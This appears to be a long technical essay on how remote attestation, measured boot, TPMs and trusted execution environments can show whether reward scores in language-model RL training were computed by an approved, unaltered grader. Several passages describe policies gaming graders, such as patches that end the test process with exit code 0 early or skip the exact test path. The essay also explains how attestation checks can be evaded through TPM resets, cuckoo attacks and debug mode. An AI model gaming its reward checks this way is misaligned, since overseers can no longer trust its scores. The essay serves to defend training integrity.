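# What remote attestation and measured boot can show about the integrity of reward computation

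## How a reward is computed and what it means for it to be intact

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does. The model, or policy, attempts a task. A program turns a record of the attempt into a number, the reward, and a training program then adjusts the policy's weights to make behaviour with a high reward more likely. AI developers use this process on large language models that have already learned from text, often to improve them at programming, mathematics and tool use. The policy learns whatever behaviour earns high rewards, so a fault in the scoring affects how the finished model behaves.

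Remote attestation and measured boot are computer security techniques. In a measured boot, a machine records a fingerprint of each piece of software before handing control to it. In remote attestation, the machine sends a signed account of its state to a distant party, who checks it and decides what to allow. A bank's server, for example, might refuse to deal with a machine that fails the check. In training, the two techniques can supply evidence about which program computed a reward, but that is only part of what a developer or an outside auditor would want to know. Following a single score through the system shows how large a part it is.

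### One score, from the sandbox to the weight update

The grader is the program that produces the score. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on this stage of training, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program such as a unit test, which runs code and checks the result. The learned judge is usually a reward model, a network fitted to human or AI preferences. Some systems combine a model and a program. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model that compares final answers in mathematics and science with reference solutions, and a sandbox that runs code in 36 programming languages. A sandbox is an environment where untrusted code can run without reaching the rest of the system.

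Take a policy that is learning to fix software bugs. It receives a bug report and a copy of the program's source code inside a sandbox, edits some files, and stops. The changes form a patch. A grader on another machine starts a fresh sandbox, applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs the tests. It sets *t* = 1 if every test passes and *t* = 0 otherwise. A reward model then reads the patch with the policy's explanation and gives a rating *q* between 0 and 1 for clarity. The grader combines the two:

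*r* = *t* × (0.8 + 0.2*q*)

A patch that passes the tests and gets a rating of 0.6 scores 0.92, while one that fails the tests scores 0, however well it reads. The grader sends *r* to the training program. The reward pipeline is everything from the policy's behaviour to the weight update.

The formula is invented, but its parts are common. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade repository tasks by applying the agent's changes to a second, newly created sandbox. *Li²SAO* (2026) does the same and also restores the protected test files before the tests run, so that a patch cannot pass by editing them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a minimal grader whose last line returns 1 if the test process exits with code 0, which conventionally means success, and 0 otherwise. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes a method that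 works like the product in the formula, in that a preference signal counts only when the code has run successfully.

Li and colleagues' training program, like many others, compares the scores of several attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 0.92, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.23, so the successful attempt counts as +0.69 and each failure as −0.23. If one of the failures falsely receives 0.92, the mean rises to 0.46. That failure then counts as +0.46, and the successful attempt's credit falls from +0.69 to +0.46. Many methods also divide by the spread of the scores, which changes the figures but not the pattern.

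### Six conditions

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Several points in the pipeline can cause the two to differ. A reward is intact when six conditions all hold.

| Condition | A failure in the bug-fixing example |
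|---|---|
| (A) The grader program and the reward model's weights are the approved ones. | A configuration file still points to last month's reward model, which overrates long explanations. |
| (B) They ran unaltered. | The approved grader starts, and an administrator then changes it in memory so that *t* is always 1. |
| (C) They ran on the recorded inputs. | The grader works through a batch and files the score of attempt 18 under attempt 17. |
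| (D) Those inputs are true to what happened. | Code in the patch ends the test process with exit code 0 before any test has run, and the log shows a pass. |
| (E) The training program used the score that the grader returned. | A sign error in the training code turns 0.92 into −0.92. |
| (F) The score tracks the intended goal. | No test covers the case in the bug report, so a patch that leaves the bug in place passes. |

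Conditions C and D both concern inputs, but either can fail without the other. C requires the patch and test log on file to be the ones the grader scored, while D requires that record to match what actually happened. Graders often depend on a report that the untrusted code could have influenced. In *Code-A1* (2026), for example, the pipeline reads execution results from the sandbox's printed output. An auditor could confirm that the grader scored exactly that output and still not know whether the tests had run.

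*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a real case of the sign error in the table. A change to the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while it optimised for the opposite of what the human raters wanted. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after the run had ended. The ratings themselves were fine. Since the drift penalty flipped too, the fault was probably in the code that combined the terms for training, downstream of the reward model, which makes it a failure of E.

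E covers only the score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, that corrupted the weight updates while the training loss fell as expected. Nobody noticed until a contributor compared the code with a published specification. All six conditions could have held during those runs, so an intact reward does not guarantee a correct update.

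Condition F differs from the rest because it concerns the choice of scoring rule. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a small, clear case when they reviewed their scorer before using it as a reward. In Greek, 17.500 means seventeen and a half thousand. The scorer took the point for an English decimal point, read 17.5, and marked the right answer wrong. It also turned 3,5 (three and a half) into 35. The errors affected only five answers in 1,100. The scorer was the approved program, ran unaltered, and worked on true inputs, so every technical check on the machine would have come back clean.

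Weak tests do more harm. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests of 49 real bug-fixing tasks without solving the problem. For 22.4% of the tasks, it produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, and a stronger model did so for 57.8%. Not every difference matters, and the figures drop to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only the tasks where the difference showed up on an input that the bug report mentions. Rajan then examined 873 attempts that other developers had kept as training data because they passed their tests, and estimated that 6.9% were wrong fixes. One of these patches checks for the exact path that the test uses and skips it. Other language models made the final judgements and no person labelled a case, so the 6.9% is rough (the reviews ranged from 6.4% to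 10.5%).

Faulty tasks can also give a policy a zero when it has done nothing wrong. Li and colleagues ran all 14,601 of their task environments before training and found that 6.9% were invalid, in most cases because the environment failed its own check of the starting state.

No evidence about a machine can settle F. Such evidence might establish that a particular test suite ran on a particular patch and that every test passed. Whether the suite captures the bug depends on the suite and on what the developer wanted, not on the machine. To find out, Rajan had to compare patches with reference fixes, write new inputs and judge the results. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "tampering" only for improper influence on the reward function or on the information that reaches it, which excludes "gaming" a function that works as written. Gaming violates F but need not violate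 any of A to E.

### Three adversaries

The failures described so far were mostly accidents. To specify a security mechanism, we also need to identify who might cause a failure, either on purpose or because of pressure towards it, and what that party controls. Three cases matter for rewards.

The policy itself is one, and it needs no intention to cheat. If one attempt in a thousand happens to end the test process early and collects 0.92, the update makes such attempts more common. What the policy can reach depends on its sandbox, and sandboxes vary a good deal. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives its agents an unprivileged account in a disposable container where they can read files but not change them. Li and colleagues let the agent work as root, the account with full administrative control, on their terminal tasks, and rely on the isolation of the virtual machine around it. They bring the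 tests into the sandbox only after the agent has exited, so the policy can't read them, but it can still alter the system they will run on. A policy inside a sandbox could therefore break D or F. To break A, B, C or E, it would ordinarily have to escape or find a flaw in how the grader handles its output.

An insider or intruder who controls the host is a much more capable adversary. The host is the machine the grader runs on, including its firmware, its hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines) and its administrators. This adversary can replace the reward model's file, edit the grader in memory, give it a different patch to grade, or change the reward from 0 to 0.92 on its way to the training program. Ordinary software protections do not help, because the adversary administers them.

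The last case is a developer who wants to deceive an outside auditor. Suppose the developer promises to train with a reward model that penalizes insecure code, trains with a different one, and shows the auditor logs from the promised one. Training runs as the developer intends. The developer owns the machines, wrote the grader and keeps all the records, so its logs are weak evidence. The auditor needs a statement that the machine's owner could not have forged. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the same problem for safety filters, where a prover has to convince a verifier that a known program produced a certain output from a certain input.

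### Hashes, signatures and chains of certificates

The fingerprint mentioned above is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. Li and colleagues fix the exact version of their agent program by its SHA-256 hash. An auditor who has the hash of the approved grader can likewise recognise that grader anywhere. A match shows that a grader is the approved one but doesn't show that it grades well, since a grader with a bug has a hash too.

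A hash sent over a network proves little by itself, because an intruder can send the right one from a machine running the wrong program. Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that anyone can use to check them. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. If the machine's owner can copy the key, the owner can sign anything, which is why, as *PAL\*M* (2026) notes, remote attestation requires hardware that can store a private key and use it securely.

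The auditor still has to know that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a laptop in the developer's office. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. In a certificate chain, the chip maker's main key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of the key in the chip. The auditor stores the maker's public key in advance and checks each signature in the chain. The auditor accepts the stored key, called the trust anchor, without further proof.

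The trusted computing base of a security claim is the set of parts that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. For the claim "the approved grader computed this score" on an ordinary server, the base includes the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the operating system, the grader's own libraries and everyone with an administrator's password. One bad part is enough to break the claim, so engineers try to keep the base small. A trusted execution environment, a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, is used to remove the hypervisor and the administrators from the base.

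### Who checks whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms for the parties in remote attestation. It is an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document and prescribes no particular protocol. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, and a reference-value provider gives the verifier the hashes that acceptable software should have. The verifier also applies a set of rules called its "appraisal policy", which is unrelated to the policy being trained.

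In the bug-fixing example, the grading machine is the attester. The other roles depend on the adversary. If the adversary is an intruder, the relying party can be the training program, which is set up to reject scores from any machine that fails appraisal, and the developer's own security team can run the verifier. This arrangement does not protect against a dishonest developer. In that case the relying party is the auditor, who must run the verifier or choose someone independent to run it, and who also needs a reason to accept the reference values. If the developer supplies the "approved" hash and nobody has examined the program behind it, a successful check shows only that the machine loaded the program the developer chose. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to a similar case, an AI system that assesses grant applications,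 and claims only that a passed check is evidence that the system started with the approved software on genuine hardware.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Evidence can inform that choice but cannot entirely replace it. Each layer of software on the grading machine can provide evidence about the layer above it, but nothing beneath the lowest component can report on it. For that component, the verifier can rely only on the endorser's statements. RFC 9334 notes that such components are usually called roots of trust.

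## Roots of trust and measured boot

Trusting a computer with a sensitive task requires some knowledge of its state, as Parno, McCune and Perrig observe in *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*. If the operating system computes the grader's hash, an intruder who has altered the operating system can make it return the approved hash whatever is on the disk. The bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, could check the operating system first, but an intruder could alter the bootloader too. Adding another check before each one leads to the kind of regress in the joke that opens *Turtles All The Way Down*, by McCune, Perrig and colleagues, in which a flat earth rests on a tortoise, which rests on another, and so on. On a real machine, the checks stop at the roots of trust.

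The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification, describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". People can still examine how a manufacturer built a root, and a certificate can record who made it and how thoroughly experts evaluated it.

### Measuring, storing and reporting

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small security processor whose state is separate from the machine it reports on. Some TPMs are chips on the motherboard, and others are programs that the main processor runs in a protected mode. Either way, the rest of the machine can reach the TPM only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group still revises the design, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a version from March 2026 as the latest.

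The specification requires three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement takes the first hash. It is usually the main processor running a short piece of code that always executes first after a reset. The root of trust for storage keeps the hashes in the TPM's own memory, where no other software can overwrite them. The root of trust for reporting, also provided by the TPM, signs a statement of the stored values with a private key that the TPM does not release.

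A fault in any one of the roots can mislead an auditor. If the reporting key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign any values. If the storage fails, an intruder can erase the trace of a malicious bootloader. A corrupt measuring root is perhaps the worst case, because the TPM goes on storing and signing correctly. On one model of Dell laptop, a 51-byte patch to the measuring code made it send the TPM the hash of unmodified firmware, and the TPM signed the false value.

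The roots also have to belong to the same machine. Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, describes a cuckoo attack, in which malicious software passes the verifier's request to a TPM in another machine the attacker controls, so the verifier receives a genuine reply about the wrong computer. A dishonest developer could do this without malicious software by keeping one machine with the approved grader for the auditor and computing the training scores on another. The specification provides for a platform certificate, in which an authority vouches that a particular TPM is physically attached to a particular machine. Parno considered several remedies and judged none fully satisfying.

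### From power-on to the grader

Suppose the grading machine from the bug-fixing example is an ordinary Linux server with a TPM. When it is switched on, the processor runs start-up code that hashes the firmware and sends the hash to the TPM. The firmware prepares the hardware, hashes the bootloader, and sends that hash to the TPM before running the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel hashes the grader's program file before running it.

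| Program in control | What it hashes before handing over | Usual TPM register |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | Firmware | 0 |
| Firmware | Bootloader | 4 |
| Bootloader | Kernel and its initial files | 9 or 11 |
| Kernel | Grader program | 10 |

A TPM has 24 such registers. The Trusted Computing Group reserves registers 0 to 7 for the platform and 8 to 15 for the operating system and its services (Lacko and Švenda, 2026, *TPMSpy*). Linux distributions differ in exactly how they use registers 8 to 15.

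Measured boot depends on each program hashing its successor before the successor runs. Suppose an intruder has replaced the kernel. The approved bootloader hashes the replacement and sends the hash to the TPM before the intruder's code runs. That code can then send false hashes for everything that follows, including the approved hash for a grader it has altered. But the TPM already holds the replacement kernel's hash, which doesn't match the approved kernel's.

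An auditor can work upwards from the root of trust because a sound program always records the hash of the first compromised one. The auditor assumes the start-up code is sound, so the hash it records for the firmware is correct. If that hash belongs to firmware that measures bootloaders correctly, the bootloader's recorded hash is also correct. The same reasoning applies to each later program, up to the grader.

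### The extend rule

The argument only works if the intruder's kernel cannot erase its own hash afterwards. Software cannot write to a TPM's registers directly. *BootKeeper* (2019) describes the one operation available, which is called "extend":

new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them. The registers reset to zero when the machine restarts, as *HyperEnclave* (2022) notes, and after that they can only be extended. The result always has the same length, so one register can be extended with any number of measurements.

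The register's final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as on what they are, as a toy function shows. Let H(x, y) = (7x + 3y + 5) mod 101, where x is the register's current value, y is the new measurement, and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the register starts at 0, the bootloader's hash is 10 and the kernel's is 20. Extending by 10 gives 3 × 10 + 5 = 35. Extending by 20 then gives 7 × 35 + 3 × 20 + 5 = 310, which leaves a remainder of 7. In the opposite order, the register goes to 65 and then to 86.

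This toy function would be useless in practice. Suppose the register holds 86 and an intruder wants it to hold 7. The intruder needs a number *y* for which 7 × 86 + 3*y* + 5 leaves a remainder of 7, and a line of algebra gives *y* = 2. The TPM would accept the 2 because it cannot check whether a number it receives is the hash of anything. With SHA-256, nobody knows a better way to find such a number than guessing, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros. Software can therefore always change a register, but it has no practical way to set it to a chosen value.

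Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also puts the start-up code back in control, so the chain begins again from the root. The protection fails if someone can reset the TPM while the rest of the machine keeps running. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that do this to certain types of TPM. In the toy case, the intruder's kernel would reset the register to 0, extend it by 10 and by 20, and leave the 7 that the auditor expects.

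### Replaying the log

A final value such as 7 is hard to interpret. Real registers often combine several measurements, and a single firmware update changes the result completely. The machine therefore keeps an event log, which lists each measurement and what it covered. The verifier receives this log along with a signed copy of the registers.

The verifier starts from zero and repeats the calculation. If the log lists 10 for the bootloader and 20 for the kernel, the replay gives 35 and then 7, which matches the register. The verifier can then look up 10 and 20 among its reference values and decide whether to accept each one. The log is stored in ordinary memory, where an intruder can edit it, but the edited log would no longer match the register. For example, if the kernel's true hash was 21, the register holds 10, while a log edited to list 20 still replays to 7.

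A successful replay shows that the log correctly lists what reached the register, but not whether anything ran without a measurement, which is harder to check. Lacko and Švenda built a tool that sits between a virtual machine and its software TPM and captures every command. They booted several versions of Linux 1,000 times each. The main event log agreed with the captured commands for the early stages of the boot, but some later measurements went into separate files, including those of individual program files in register 10. An auditor who asks only for the main log cannot reproduce the registers that hold these later measurements.

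They also found a measurement that nobody had documented. One bootloader had been recording the kernel's start-up options in register 8 since 2016, but its documentation didn't mention this until 2021. An auditor in the years between would have seen an unexplained value on a healthy machine. The tool's makers acknowledge that it can't detect a component that nobody measures, because there is no command to the TPM for it to capture.

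### Recording and refusing

*simTPM* (2019) contrasts measured boot, which lets any component run, with secure boot, which verifies each component and aborts the start-up if a check fails. *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1997) describes an early version of secure boot, in which code runs only if it is explicitly trusted or has passed an integrity check. Secure boot today usually checks digital signatures, so any program signed with an accepted key may run. The Trusted Computing Group's philosophy for measured boot, by contrast, is that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

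For a grader, the difference between secure boot and measured boot matters most with old versions. Last month's grading software still has the developer's valid signature, so secure boot lets it start unless someone has revoked it. Its hash differs from this month's, so measured boot leaves a different value in the register. However, measured boot alone would let an altered grader produce scores until somebody checked the register.

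Many machines use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot keeps out an intruder who has no signing key, and the measurements show which of the signed versions ran. Secure boot adds very little protection against a dishonest developer, who can sign any software, so an outside auditor needs the hashes from measured boot.

### Other places to start the chain

The chain described so far begins only at reset, and the specification calls its first link a static root of trust for measurement. One drawback is that a lot of firmware, much of it closed to inspection, runs before the grader and has to be trusted. Some processors offer an alternative called late launch, or a dynamic root of trust for measurement. A special instruction makes the processor protect a region of memory, hash the code there and start it from a known state, without a reboot. The hash goes into registers that ordinary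 software cannot reset, so an intruder can't imitate the procedure. The chain then no longer includes the bootloader or much of the firmware, although firmware that stays active in the background can still be a threat on some machines.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, suits small devices with no TPM, and it builds measurements into keys instead of registers. The hardware holds a secret that is unique to the device. At reset it combines that secret with the hash of the first program, gives the result to the program, and blocks access to the original until the next reset:

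first secret = H(device secret || hash of first program)

The first program combines its own secret with the hash of the second program and passes the result to the second program as its secret. The second does the same for the third, and so on up the chain. Each program derives signing keys from the secret it receives, and the program below it certifies them. If someone alters a program, it receives a different secret and derives different keys, so it cannot sign as the approved version. The verifier checks a chain of certificates instead of replaying a log, and each certificate can include the hash of the program it covers.

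### Files and weights

A grader consists of many files, and most of them load after the kernel has started. Linux can continue the measurements with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The kernel hashes files as programs open or execute them, under rules that an administrator sets, then extends register 10 and adds an entry to a separate log. Lacko and Švenda report that IMA can produce hundreds of measurements. Programs do not always open their files in the same order, so two healthy machines can have different values in register 10. In practice, the verifier has to replay IMA's log and judge the entries one at a time.

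Hashing a whole file works well for a script but is awkward for a large reward model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. The machine would have to read all of it to compute one hash, then make sure nobody changed the file before loading it.

A hash tree avoids most of this. The Linux kernel's version, dm-verity, typically divides a disk volume into 4,096-byte blocks and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fill a new block. The system hashes these new blocks in the same way until a single root hash remains. Storing 140 GB of weights takes about 34 million data blocks, with four levels of hash blocks above them. To check one block of weights, the kernel computes at most five hashes and compares the last with the root. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its block and every hash on the path to the root, so the comparison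 fails.

Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in confidential virtual machines (whose memory the processor shields from the host), describes a complete chain of this kind in its documentation. The processor measures the firmware and the kernel at boot. The kernel's start-up options contain the hash of a configuration file, which in turn contains the root hash of the weights. The weights load from disk after boot, so the processor never measures them. The boot measurement still determines which weights the machine can use, because the approved software rejects any disk volume that does not match the root hash. The same arrangement would work for a reward model.

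### Sealing a key to a state

The TPM can also enforce a simple check itself, without the verifier, through sealing. It encrypts some data and decrypts it only if chosen registers hold the values that the data's owner specified. *BootKeeper* gives the example of a disk that unlocks only if the machine has started with the expected hardware and software. Windows and Linux both use sealing for disk encryption.

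A developer could seal the key that decrypts the reward model's weights. The specification also allows a signing key that the TPM will use only when the registers hold particular values. If the training program accepted only scores signed with such a key, a machine with an altered kernel could not supply any, even if nobody examined its logs.

Sealing makes maintenance harder because every approved update to a measured component changes the registers, and operators must then reseal the data to the new values or lose access to it. Sealing also protects the data only until the TPM releases it. Once the TPM has decrypted the key to the weights, the key is in the machine's memory, where an intruder who later takes control of the machine can copy it.

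### When the register is right and the grader is wrong

Suppose the approved grader reads test logs with a library that mishandles very long lines. A patch prints such a line during its tests and gains control of the grader, which then returns *t* = 1 for everything. The register does not change, because the machine has loaded no new file. Once people learn of the bug, the verifier can remove the grader's hash from its reference values and reject the machine from then on, but the register cannot show which earlier scores came from a hijacked grader. A similar bug in the bootloader or kernel is worse, because the auditor assumes that a program with the approved hash measures its successor correctly, and a hijacked one may not.

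A file can also change after it is measured. If the grader hashes the reward model's file at 9:00, extends a register with the hash, and reopens the file at 9:01 to load it, an administrator could swap the file in between. The register would then contain the approved hash while memory contained a different model. Security engineers call this a gap between time of measurement and time of use. The simplest remedy is to read the file into protected memory once, then hash and use that copy. A hash tree also closes the gap for changes on disk, because the kernel checks each block as it reads it. IMA can catch some cases by recording a violation when one program opens a file for writing while another is reading it.

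None of these remedies covers weights that are already in memory, where an administrator with control of the kernel can edit them. Such an edit breaks condition B, whereas swapping the file before loading breaks condition A. The problem of in-memory edits grows the longer the grader runs. If a grader scored attempts from Monday to Sunday, its boot registers would hold the same values all week whatever happened to its memory, so evidence about the running program has to come from elsewhere.

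Configuration is easier to overlook. The earlier example of a failure of A was a configuration file that still pointed to last month's reward model. If nobody arranged to measure that file, machines with the right and wrong settings have identical register values. Replaying the log doesn't reveal the difference either, because the log includes only what was measured and so still matches the register.

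A system's measurements can differ from what its documentation suggests. Lacko and Švenda tested Fedora 43 with the kernel and its options bundled into one image. Based on the documentation, they expected a measurement of the start-up options in register 12, but none appeared. Some other measurement may have covered the bundled options, but an auditor who relied on the documentation would have looked in the wrong place. For a grader, the things to measure include the test suite, the environment variables, the prompt given to any model that acts as a judge, and the constants in the scoring formula.

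The last case needs no attacker on the machine. A developer publishes a grading image, the auditor reads its code and approves its hash, and the image starts by downloading "the latest reward model" from the developer's server. Every measurement matches, yet the developer can substitute any reward model at any time. The auditor approved code that allows this, and the download is visible in that code. The auditor could ask for an image that contains the expected hash of the weights and rejects any others, as in Tinfoil's design. Or the image could hash whatever it downloads and extend a register with that hash before using the model, so that the developer can update the model but every update appears in the log. I expect most auditors would prefer the fixed hash if the reward model stays the same throughout a run, and the recorded hash if it doesn't.

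### What a matching register proves

If a register on the grading machine holds the reference value, that alone proves only that the expected measurements, and no others, reached the register in the expected order since the last restart. This assumes that the hash function is secure, the TPM works and nobody has reset the TPM separately from the machine.

Concluding condition A from this requires two further premises. The measuring root and every program in the chain must have hashed their successors correctly, and the measurements must cover everything that A mentions, including the reward model's weights. If both premises hold, the machine loaded the approved grader and the approved reward model, so A was true at load time. If the measurements leave out the weights, the register supports only the part of A about the program.

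A register value is a hash, so it is evidence about a particular machine only if a TPM has signed it with a key the verifier has reason to trust.

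## What an attestation report says and how it is checked

A TPM can supply that signature, but it does not protect the grader's memory from an administrator. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor keeps the rest of the machine out of the grader's memory, and the platform produces a signed report of the software that started inside the TEE.

### What a TEE isolates

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single program, called an enclave, from the operating system and hypervisor. This reduces the trusted computing base to the processor, the TEE's firmware and the enclave's own code, as Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) explain in *They don't care about this*, a study of how developers build TEE software. But an ordinary program usually needs changes, or an extra layer of software, to run as an enclave.

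Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. A grader with a Python interpreter, a few thousand library files and a reward model can run in one without being rewritten. The guest operating system runs there too, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Huang, Kao and colleagues regard this as a significant security concern in *EXIA*.

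Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are also isolated virtual machines, but Amazon's hypervisor isolates them and Amazon signs the report. An enclave has no network connection or lasting storage, and it communicates only with the virtual machine that launched it. This isolation can protect a grader from the developer's administrators. An auditor who accepts the report trusts Amazon as both host and endorser, whereas with TDX or SEV-SNP the endorser is the chip maker.

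In all these designs, the host still schedules the processor and carries the network and disk traffic, so it can stop the grader, delay it or discard a score it sends. But if the hardware works as designed, the host can't read or change the grader's memory. This protects condition B (the grader ran unaltered) against an administrator, which boot measurements could not do.

### One report, field by field

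Suppose the bug-fixing grader runs in a TDX trust domain. To get a report, it calls the TDX module, the Intel software that manages trust domains, and passes it 64 bytes of arbitrary data. The processor returns a report with a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that only the same processor can verify. Because a remote auditor cannot verify this code, another component on the machine, Intel's quoting enclave, checks it and signs the report's contents with a key that outsiders can check. Intel calls the signed version a quote.

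The main fields, with sizes from Intel's specification, have close counterparts on AMD machines:

| Content | TDX field | Size | SEV-SNP counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | 48 bytes | Launch digest |
| Run-time registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | None |
| Platform version | TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Firmware version numbers |
| Debug status | First bit of TDATTRIBUTES | 1 bit | A bit in the guest policy |
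| Free data | REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA |
| Signature | Quote signature | 64 bytes | Signature by a key of AMD's security processor |

*SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines, says that the launch measurement records the guest's initial configuration and firmware image. Two customers who use the same firmware and configuration can therefore have the same launch measurement but run entirely different graders. Measurements of the kernel and the grader appear only in the run-time registers, which software extends in the same way as a TPM's registers.

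SEV-SNP has a single measurement, the launch digest. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the hypervisor directs AMD's security processor to load the first pages of memory, and the security processor hashes their contents and layout to produce the digest. Nothing extends the digest afterwards. A designer who wants it to cover the kernel can put the kernel's hash in the initial image and have the firmware enforce it, or run a software TPM inside the virtual machine. The owner can also sign an "identity block" containing the expected digest, which the security processor compares with the actual one.

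The platform version is a set of numbers that rise as Intel patches the components underneath the trust domain. A separate field holds a hash of the TDX module. When the debug bit is 1, the host can access the trust domain's private memory and processor state, and Intel's specification classifies the trust domain as untrusted.

TDX also has fields for a configuration identifier, which could help with the unmeasured configuration file described earlier. The operator could put the file's hash in one of these fields when launching the trust domain, and the grader could start only if the file's hash matches. Without that check, the field doesn't show which file the grader used.

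The free data field can hold a nonce, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. The platform signs these bytes without interpreting them, so the signature shows only that software in the trust domain supplied them.

The quoting enclave's signature covers the quote's header and body, which total 632 bytes. Another Intel enclave on the machine certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key that Intel has certified. The quote usually includes the whole certificate chain. On AMD machines, firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the platform version (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*), so a firmware update changes the key.

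### The verifier's procedure

If the auditor runs the verifier, the auditor first sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before, and the grading software puts it in the free data field. Any report that contains the nonce must be newer than the request. Without this step, the developer could run the approved grader once, save the report, and keep sending it while another program computes the scores. The nonce does not show when the software started.

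The auditor then checks the signatures, from the one on the quote up to Intel's root key, the trust anchor. Without this check, anyone could write the right hashes into a file and sign it on a laptop. A certificate still passes this check after someone steals its key, so the auditor also needs Intel's current list of revoked certificates. Intel's verification library compares the list's expiry date with a time that the caller supplies, but an expired list alone produces only a warning in a separate output, not an error. A verifier that looks only for errors could therefore keep using an expired list.

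The library then checks the platform version against signed data from Intel on which versions have known flaws, and classifies the machine accordingly. If a signature is bad or a key has been revoked, verification fails. For other results, such as "out of date" or "configuration needed", the verifier decides whether to accept the report. An auditor who ignores these results may accept a validly signed report from a machine with a published flaw that lets the host break the isolation.

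One of these results, advice to relaunch the trust domain, is awkward for long training runs. Intel allows operators to update some TDX components while a trust domain is running, and the library then returns this result because the trust domain started on the older version. If the grader started on Monday and the operator installed the patch on Wednesday, the auditor has to decide whether to trust the scores from Monday and Tuesday.

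The debug bit takes one line of code to check. Suppose an administrator launches the approved grader with debugging on and then edits its memory so that *t* is always 1. The launch measurement and the registers still match, the certificates are valid and the platform is fully patched, so only the debug bit shows that something is wrong.

The auditor can now compare the measurements with the reference values, replaying the event log to check the run-time registers. Anyone can rent a TDX machine from a cloud provider, so without this comparison a grader that returns 0.92 for everything would pass with a genuine Intel signature. I suspect a partial comparison is a more common mistake than skipping it entirely. A verifier that checks only the launch measurement confirms the firmware but accepts any kernel and grader the host loaded on top.

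The relying party then decides which platform statuses to accept. A training program might reject scores from any machine that isn't fully up to date, while an auditor might allow a week for patching. Intel also runs a verification service, Trust Authority, which returns the platform's status along with other findings. A relying party that uses it depends on Intel for the appraisal as well as for the chip.

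### Where reference values come from

A reference value can be trusted only after somebody has read the source code, compiled it, and confirmed that the result has the same hash as the deployed program. The build must be reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Few users could do this work themselves, so Wilde and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of skilled people could do it and publish the values for everyone else.

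Their study suggests that this is rarely possible at present. Of the 115 TEE deployments they examined, 88 lacked either source code with build instructions or a reference to compare against. They reproduced ten of the other 27, three of them only with information that the developers had not published. They could not trace the remaining 91% of deployments back to source code. The sample consists largely of SGX projects, and 27% of it is academic prototypes, so the figure may not apply to the graders of large AI developers. Still, only 12% of the non-academic projects were reproducible.

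The mismatches often had mundane causes. For one Microsoft framework, the hash matched only after the developers revealed the folder path used on their build server. Two other packages generated a new certificate during every build, and the hash covered the certificate. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed said they did not prioritise reproducibility or did not consider it. Tools designed for repeatable builds seem to help, but the evidence is only three successes among seven projects.

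None of the three TDX deployments was reproducible. In the one with both source code and a reference, the launch measurement and one run-time register matched, but the other three registers did not. The developers had not replied by the time of writing. An auditor could therefore link only part of that system's report to code that anyone had read.

Reward models are even harder to check. An auditor can read a scoring script but learns nothing useful from reading 70 billion weights, and retraining the model would rarely reproduce the same file bit for bit. For weights, the reference value can show that the machine used the same model that somebody tested, but evidence about how the model behaves has to come from the tests.

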